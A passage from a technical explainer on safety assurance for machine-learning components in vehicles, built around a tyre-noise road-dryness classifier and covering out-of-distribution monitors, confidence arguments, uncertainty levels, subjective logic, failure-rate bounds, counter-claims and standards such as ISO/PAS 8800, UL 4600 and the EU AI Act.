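Here *z* is the list of features, μ is their average in the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two frequency bands each have a standard deviation of one unit and usually get louder together, with a correlation of 0.9. A recording in which both are one unit above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. If one band is a unit above average and the other a unit below, the distance is about 4.5. The Euclidean distance is 1.4 in both cases, so only the Mahalanobis distance shows that the second recording is unusual.

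Engineers then choose a threshold, which sets the balance between missed warnings and false alarms. Both errors appear in the available results. SMIRK's anomaly detector raised false alarms, rejecting some real pedestrians along with the false detections. Tesla's degradation detection system warned too late or not at all in the nine crashes. Those crashes establish that the system can fail but not how often, because the public does not know how many times it gave a correct warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct and incorrect results, and for details of changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

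When unfamiliar conditions are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of drives with an unfamiliar condition and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. If one drive in 1,000 contains such a condition, 100,000 drives will produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The tyre-noise function can fall back on the safe default each time, but engineers who want to use the alarms to find missing factors have to review about 54 recordings for each one that contains an unfamiliar condition.

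A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, because correct detection gives no protection if the driver overlooks the alert. NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the audible chime.

### Defining what is familiar

An argument that relies on a monitor for unfamiliar inputs is partly circular. Engineers use the monitor because their domain model may be incomplete, but they used that model to decide which data to collect, and the monitor learns from those data which inputs are familiar.

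The definition can lead to missed warnings and false alarms. If the training recordings include a few drives on a troublesome surface, the monitor may treat that surface as familiar even though the classifier does badly there. If the team never recorded a harmless type of tyre, every car that has it may set off the alarm. Familiarity depends only on what data the team collected, so tests are still needed to establish that the function works on familiar inputs.

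Choosing a threshold raises the same difficulty. Engineers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to estimate how many a monitor will catch, but they can collect or invent only the ones they think of. A tyre-noise monitor that detects gravel, snow and a broken microphone may still miss a surface that nobody included. Engineers can make the test harder by removing one listed condition at a time from the training data, retraining the monitor and checking whether it detects the missing condition. Good results for many conditions would give some reason to expect the monitor to detect an unknown one.

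The argument is not entirely circular, because the monitor compares new recordings with earlier recordings, not with the experts' list. It can therefore raise an alarm when a factor the experts overlooked changes the sound in a new way. But it cannot detect the problem when a wet road produces the same features as a familiar dry one. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, engineers cannot manage this deepest kind of uncertainty from the system's perspective, because the system lacks the necessary knowledge or observations.

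A different sensor can supply some of those observations. If an optical sensor detects water while the microphones indicate a dry road, the conflict is informative even if the sound is familiar. In mid-2021, Tesla instead began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. Software that uses camera images to judge whether the cameras have a clear view may be misled by the same glare or dust that affects vehicle detection. NHTSA has asked for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system.

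### Changes after release

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that a safety argument made only at design time can quickly become obsolete. Highway authorities lay new kinds of asphalt, tyre makers change their rubber, microphones collect dirt and lose sensitivity, and developers update the software. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that engineers can be uncertain whether the argument will remain valid, among other things, and recommends that they keep refining it after release.

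Strictly, any such change resets the count of collision-free kilometres to zero. A qualitative argument can lose less, because engineers can work out which reasons the change affects. For the tyre-noise function, the effects might be:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| A new rubber mixture comes on the market | Smoothness of the classifier; inspection of the prototypes | Range of tyres in the domain model; tests and field drives with the new tyre |
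| The carmaker fits a different microphone | List of tyres and road surfaces | Feature extraction, prototypes, margins, tests and field drives |
| Developers retrain the classifier | Domain model; existing recordings, which they can replay | Margins, inspection and all test results |

This saving depends on noticing the change. A carmaker knows when it replaces a microphone but may not hear about a new road surface. It can look for signs of change in the fleet's data. If the monitor normally raises an alarm on 2% of drives, a month with 10,000 drives should produce about 200 alarms, with a standard deviation of 14 if the drives are independent. A month with 260 alarms deserves investigation, though the cause may be just unusually wet weather.

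A correction changes the system, so it needs its own evidence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the software update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Engineers can calculate how long corrected software must run without an incident before that record is good evidence that the correction worked. Waymo's 13 closed-lane incidents in two months average 6.5 a month. With the same amount of freeway driving, the old software would have only about a 5% chance of going two weeks without an incident, so two weeks without one would be good evidence of some improvement. To claim with 95% confidence that the correction had cut the rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about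 four and a half months with no incidents and no other changes to the software.

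## Judging whether the combined evidence is enough

Each premise of the robustness argument has some supporting evidence and some remaining doubt. A reviewer has to decide whether the combined doubt is small enough for the car to act on a "dry" report. Safety engineers disagree about how useful numbers are for that decision. A team that has spent years on a function may also judge its own argument too leniently.

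### Confidence arguments

A safety case becomes hard to read when it mixes reasons for thinking the system safe with reasons for trusting the test equipment. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed separating the two. The safety argument connects claims with evidence, and a confidence argument explains why those connections and their bases deserve trust. They expected the separation to make both arguments clearer and to keep out unnecessary evidence.

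A marker called an assurance claim point shows where a confidence argument attaches to the safety argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* gives the example of an argument that engineers have dealt with every hazard, which needs a confidence argument that they found every hazard. Claim points can mark context, evidence or an inference from sub-claims to a claim. At each one, the engineers give grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true, identify the remaining doubts (assurance deficits), and explain why those doubts are tolerable.

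For the tyre-noise function, the entries might look like this (they are invented):

| Assertion | Grounds | Remaining doubt | Why it may be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the domain model lists every factor that matters | Two groups of experts from different fields produced similar lists | Both may have missed a rare factor | An unfamiliar sound usually makes the function report "not dry" |
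| Evidence: the wet-road test report is correct | An optical sensor recorded whether the road was wet | The sensor misses very thin films of water | Such films hardly reduce grip |
| Inference: success with the smallest and largest tyres means success with every size | Two sizes in between had similar margins | An untested size may resonate | The margins exceed any dip that resonance could cause |

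The last column needs the most scrutiny, because every entry in it is another claim. Someone has to measure braking on a thin film of water before a reviewer can accept that the film is harmless. The reason given for the domain model fails if the missing factor makes a wet road sound like a dry one.

A team would also need reasons to trust those measurements. Burton and Herd discuss this regress in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Each judgement of confidence depends on knowledge that someone can also question. In practice, a team has to stop when another reason would no longer change the decision. Burton and Herd also note that this kind of confidence argument does not produce a figure for the whole safety case.

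### Four levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd compare the doubts in an argument using a scale from the work of the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the table apply the scale to tyre noise.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | The same wet road sounds slightly different on each pass |
| 2 | How precisely the available evidence determines a probability | A hundred recordings leave a wider margin of error than 10,000 |
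| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The recordings may include too few worn tyres |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows how the situation is structured | A property of the road that nobody has considered may affect the sound |

Engineers can express the first two levels as variances and confidence intervals. At level 3, they may have to use subjective probabilities. At level 4, they can no longer produce reliable figures and have to depend mostly on qualitative judgement.

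Burton and Herd grade each level on a scale from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. By their definition, an argument justifies high confidence only if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. Extra recordings can narrow a confidence interval as much as engineers want, but they don't help if nobody knows that a factor is missing.

A purely descriptive domain model leaves doubt at level 4. It lists road surfaces, tyres and weather, perhaps in a standard vocabulary, but gives no evidence that these are the factors the function responds to. Burton and Herd therefore want two more kinds of evidence: known triggering conditions, and direct observations that confirm the description. For a complex environment, they expect engineers to have trouble collecting enough of either without restricting where the system may operate.

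Their example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Experts can describe only in words what counts as a pedestrian, which leaves severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance about characteristics that matter. One proposed remedy is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that this requirement no longer depends on what counts as a pedestrian. Similarly, the tyre-noise team asked only whether the road was dry, so the function did not have to tell water from ice or wet leaves.

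Burton and Herd describe the tyre-noise safety case as convincing, which they attribute to the function's simplicity and to properties of the model and its surroundings that the team could determine with high certainty. Burton co-wrote both papers, so this judgement is not independent. The explanation also indicates when the same approach would fail, since a function with a more complex task leaves more doubt at level 4, however carefully its developers test it.

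### Turning doubt into numbers

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that include an explicit "don't know". An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* successful tests and *s* failures, the usual formulas are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Before any tests, *u* is 1. It shrinks as results accumulate, whether they are good or bad.

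*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to a component that detects cones. The component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall, the share of real cones that it found, was 95.66%. These counts give a belief of *b* = 0.9558, a disbelief of *d* = 0.0434 and an uncertainty of *u* = 0.0008. This uncertainty reflects only the size of the sample, so the method adds more to account for other doubts, such as how good the dataset is.

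Suppose engineers shift 5% of the total weight to "don't know". Belief falls to 0.908 and uncertainty rises to about 0.051. If they count half of the uncertainty as success, a common neutral choice, the estimated recall is 93.3%.

In Burton and Herd's own recall example, retold in 2026, the function passed 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. Chance alone would make this figure uncertain by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Allowing for doubts about the labels and about how representative the tests were lowered the estimate to 98.76% and its lower bound to below the target. With the neutral choice above, shifting about 1.5% of the weight to "don't know" would lower the estimate by this much. Another 40,000 tests from the same source, labelled in the same way, would not reduce those doubts.

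The example's statistical claim also depends partly on a qualitative assumption, made without proof, that the function is robust to small perturbations. Later inputs never match the test inputs exactly, and a test result applies to a slightly different input only if the function behaves the same way on both.

Even well-known datasets contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels, and human checkers confirmed 54 errors among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 15 among the 10,000 of MNIST. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a test set of 40,000 would contain about 216 wrong labels, more than the 200 failures in the recall example. Some of those apparent failures could then be correct answers, and the test could miss real failures where the function repeated the labeller's mistake.

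In experiments for *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), Herd and Burton found that single figures for common measures tend to overstate how well a model performs. Fraunhofer illustrates the work with a measured recall of 98%. The conservative estimate was 96% after allowing for uncertainty in the measurement alone, and about 95% after also accounting for the model's calibration, which is how well its stated certainty matches how often it is right.

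The weakness of all these calculations is that someone has to choose how much doubt to add. An engineer who shifted 1% of the weight instead of 5% would estimate the cone detector's recall at 95.2% instead of 93.3%, and the test results would not show which choice was better. Burton and Herd object to numerical confidence in general for a similar reason, which is that it depends on uncertain and subjective inputs. The calculations still help identify which doubt matters most. If a plausible doubt about labels can push the result below the target, checking labels is a better use of time than running more tests.

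### Failure rates weighted by use

A quantitative alternative to the qualitative robustness argument combines local robustness with the frequency of each kind of input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed it for classifiers, building on earlier work by Zhao and others in the same group. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the function gets wrong. An operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, supplies the weights:

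$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here *q_i* is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, λ*_i* is the error rate within that cell, and λ is the probability that the function misclassifies a random input.

Suppose that the sounds of wet roads fall into four cells:

| Cell | Share of wet-road samples | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
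| B | 25% | 0.04% | 0.010% |
| C | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.024% |
| D | 0.2% | Unknown | Between 0 and 0.2% |

The first three cells contribute 0.041% to the total. Cell D accounts for only one sample in 500, but nobody has tested it, so the total could be anywhere from 0.041% to 0.241%. The team would learn more from a few dozen recordings in cell D than from thousands in cell A.

A certificate for a single input shows only whether a harmful change exists within a given distance of that input. Dong and colleagues measure the proportion of nearby inputs that cause errors, because few learned functions withstand every possible change and every real application accepts some risk. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates the performance of safety-relevant ML components separately for each situation.

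The formula is a simple weighted average, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Each cell must have a single right answer, which requires inputs with different right answers to lie at least a minimum distance apart. Tyre noise may not meet this requirement, because wet and dry roads can sound almost the same. The weights must also match real use. Engineers can update them from operating data, as Dong and colleagues suggest, but before release they have only estimates. The number of cells is also a problem, because ten features with ten intervals each give ten billion cells, most of which would contain no recording.

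Inputs from outside the intended domain need separate treatment. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, count all of them as failures, since nobody can test them in a representative way. If *p*_out is the probability of such an input and *p*_test the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests support, the overall probability of a failure satisfies

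$$p \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

In one example, a function looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the probability of missing one without a warning must not exceed 0.002. To show this with 99.99% confidence, the function has to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. But some images in use may come from outside the intended domain, because cars cross into France and sign designs change. If one image in 2,000 does, *p*_test can be at most about 0.0015, which allows roughly 105 misses. A further allowance for faulty labels lowers the limit to 64.

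If *p*_out reached 0.002, even a perfect test result could not show that the function meets the target. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually cannot derive *p*_out from statistics alone and need cautious estimates from experts. The quality of the domain model therefore directly affects the figure, and an argument that uses failure rates still depends on expert analysis of the operating conditions.

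They place this calculation in one of two branches of the safety case. The other argues that the team has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Careful design and analysis are necessary for meeting the numerical target, but under this scheme they are not evidence that the team has met it. By this standard, the qualitative argument for the tyre-noise function would fill only the risk-reduction branch. The numerical branch is there because a recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can reasonably build and still be too dangerous for a driverless car.

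### Doubts that add up

Six fairly well-supported premises can leave a lot of doubt when an argument needs all of them. Suppose a reviewer gives each premise of the robustness argument a probability of 95%. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without any assumption about how they are related, it lies somewhere between

$$1 - 6 \times 0.05 = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95$$

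The lower value applies if at most one premise can be false at a time. The upper value applies if the premises are either all true or all false, for example because they depend on the same expert's understanding of the acoustics. A reviewer who does not know how the premises are related would need a probability of about 99.8% for each to reach 99% overall.

This calculation assumes that the argument fails if any premise fails. That isn't quite true of the tyre-noise argument, because the safe default can make up for some failures of the other premises. A reviewer should therefore demand the strongest evidence for the premises whose failure could cause a false "dry".

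Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can capture the confidence a safety case deserves. They also look at how well the evidence supports the claims, what doubts people have raised and how the team resolved them, and which doubts remain. A reviewer could not tell from a figure of 74% whether the missing 26% came from imprecise measurements or from a road surface nobody had thought about.

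### Confirmation bias and counter-claims

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to judge it leniently. People writing a safety case are prone to it because they start with the claim that the system is safe and then collect support for it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with writing safety cases after the design is finished and treating them as paperwork. He expects a better process to help more than a new notation would, and wants engineers to look for ways the system may be unsafe.

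The tyre-noise project was exposed to this problem because the team matched existing test reports to new objectives. Engineers who already have favourable reports may be tempted to write objectives that those reports satisfy. The team also looked for gaps, which gave some protection against this bias, but an outsider cannot tell how strict the matching was because the paper does not list the reports the team rejected.

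Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach makes counter-claims part of the safety case. A counter-claim, or defeater, is a specific reason why a claim may be false or a step in the argument may not follow. Each step has a parent claim, one or more sub-claims and usually a side-claim, which can justify inferring the parent from the sub-claims (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Claims may contain probabilities, so the method also works for quantitative arguments. The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new doubt should overturn the decision.

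For the tyre-noise function, a counter-claim might be that some smooth ice sounds like smooth dry asphalt. The engineers would record ice of different thicknesses at different temperatures and calculate the margins. If every sample is far from the threshold for "dry", on the correct side, the counter-claim fails for the kinds of ice they recorded, and later reviewers can see in the file that someone checked it. If the function classifies some samples as "dry", the robustness claim is false as it stands. The team must then change the function or narrow the claim, for example by making the car ignore "dry" reports when the temperature is near or below freezing.

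The winter may also be too mild for the team to record enough ice. The counter-claim then stays open, and someone has to accept the remaining risk explicitly, perhaps because the chassis control system limits the harm from a wrong "dry" classification. If the counter-claim had not been written down, the team might have accepted this risk without anyone noticing.

Some methods measure confidence in a claim by counting the doubts that engineers have removed. A claim with eight of ten doubts removed is better supported than the same claim with three removed, but this does not mean the claim is 80% likely to be true. The two remaining doubts may be the serious ones, and a team can raise its count by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

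Someone also has to think of the counter-claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides generic templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, which can remind engineers of familiar weaknesses. A template might prompt engineers to ask whether the test data match the conditions of use, but someone who knows winter roads still has to raise the possibility of ice. It helps if people outside the project write some of the counter-claims, because they have less reason to choose easy ones.

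A company could plant flaws in a safety case to measure how well its reviewers find them. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of these and three genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of them, so there were about five genuine flaws and about two remain. Genuine flaws are probably harder to find, since the people who wrote the safety case missed them too, so two is likely to be an underestimate.

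### Standards and law

In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI. According to Thomas and Conrad's *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (2025), it covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, and gives general guidance on system architecture. It adds to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rather than replacing them, so a manufacturer that follows all three still needs the acceptance criteria and validation targets of ISO 21448. A qualitative robustness argument can therefore be only part of the safety case.

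UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lets developers choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable safety, so they can rely more on qualitative arguments, but it also calls for them to monitor measurable indicators of safety in operation.

Aviation has a stronger tradition of numerical safety objectives for whole systems. Turning such an objective into a requirement for a learned component is harder, because existing guidance is unclear about how to derive the component's performance requirements or choose measures for them. Thomas and Conrad report that ED-324, a joint European and US process standard for AI in aeronautical products, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025.

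Railway standards give little specific guidance on AI, so developers of driverless trains have to justify the acceptable level of risk themselves. One German project, safe.trAIn, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for the perception system. The alternative of matching a human driver could be a weak requirement, because recent work cited by Thomas and Conrad found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

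Thomas and Conrad expect measures within a learned component to achieve only low integrity, perhaps comparable to QM or slightly higher. More critical applications need protection elsewhere in the system, such as a conventional component that checks the learned one or a second model of a different kind. On this view, part of the evidence for the tyre-noise function's ASIL B requirement should come from outside the classifier, for example the limits in the chassis control system.

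Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. For robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans, but it sets no figure. It covers deliberately manipulated inputs under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore argue qualitatively for robustness across conditions but would still have to give figures for accuracy.

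Article 15 does not apply directly to a tyre-noise function in a car. The Act leaves AI safety components in cars, trains and aircraft largely to the legislation for those products, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under that legislation.
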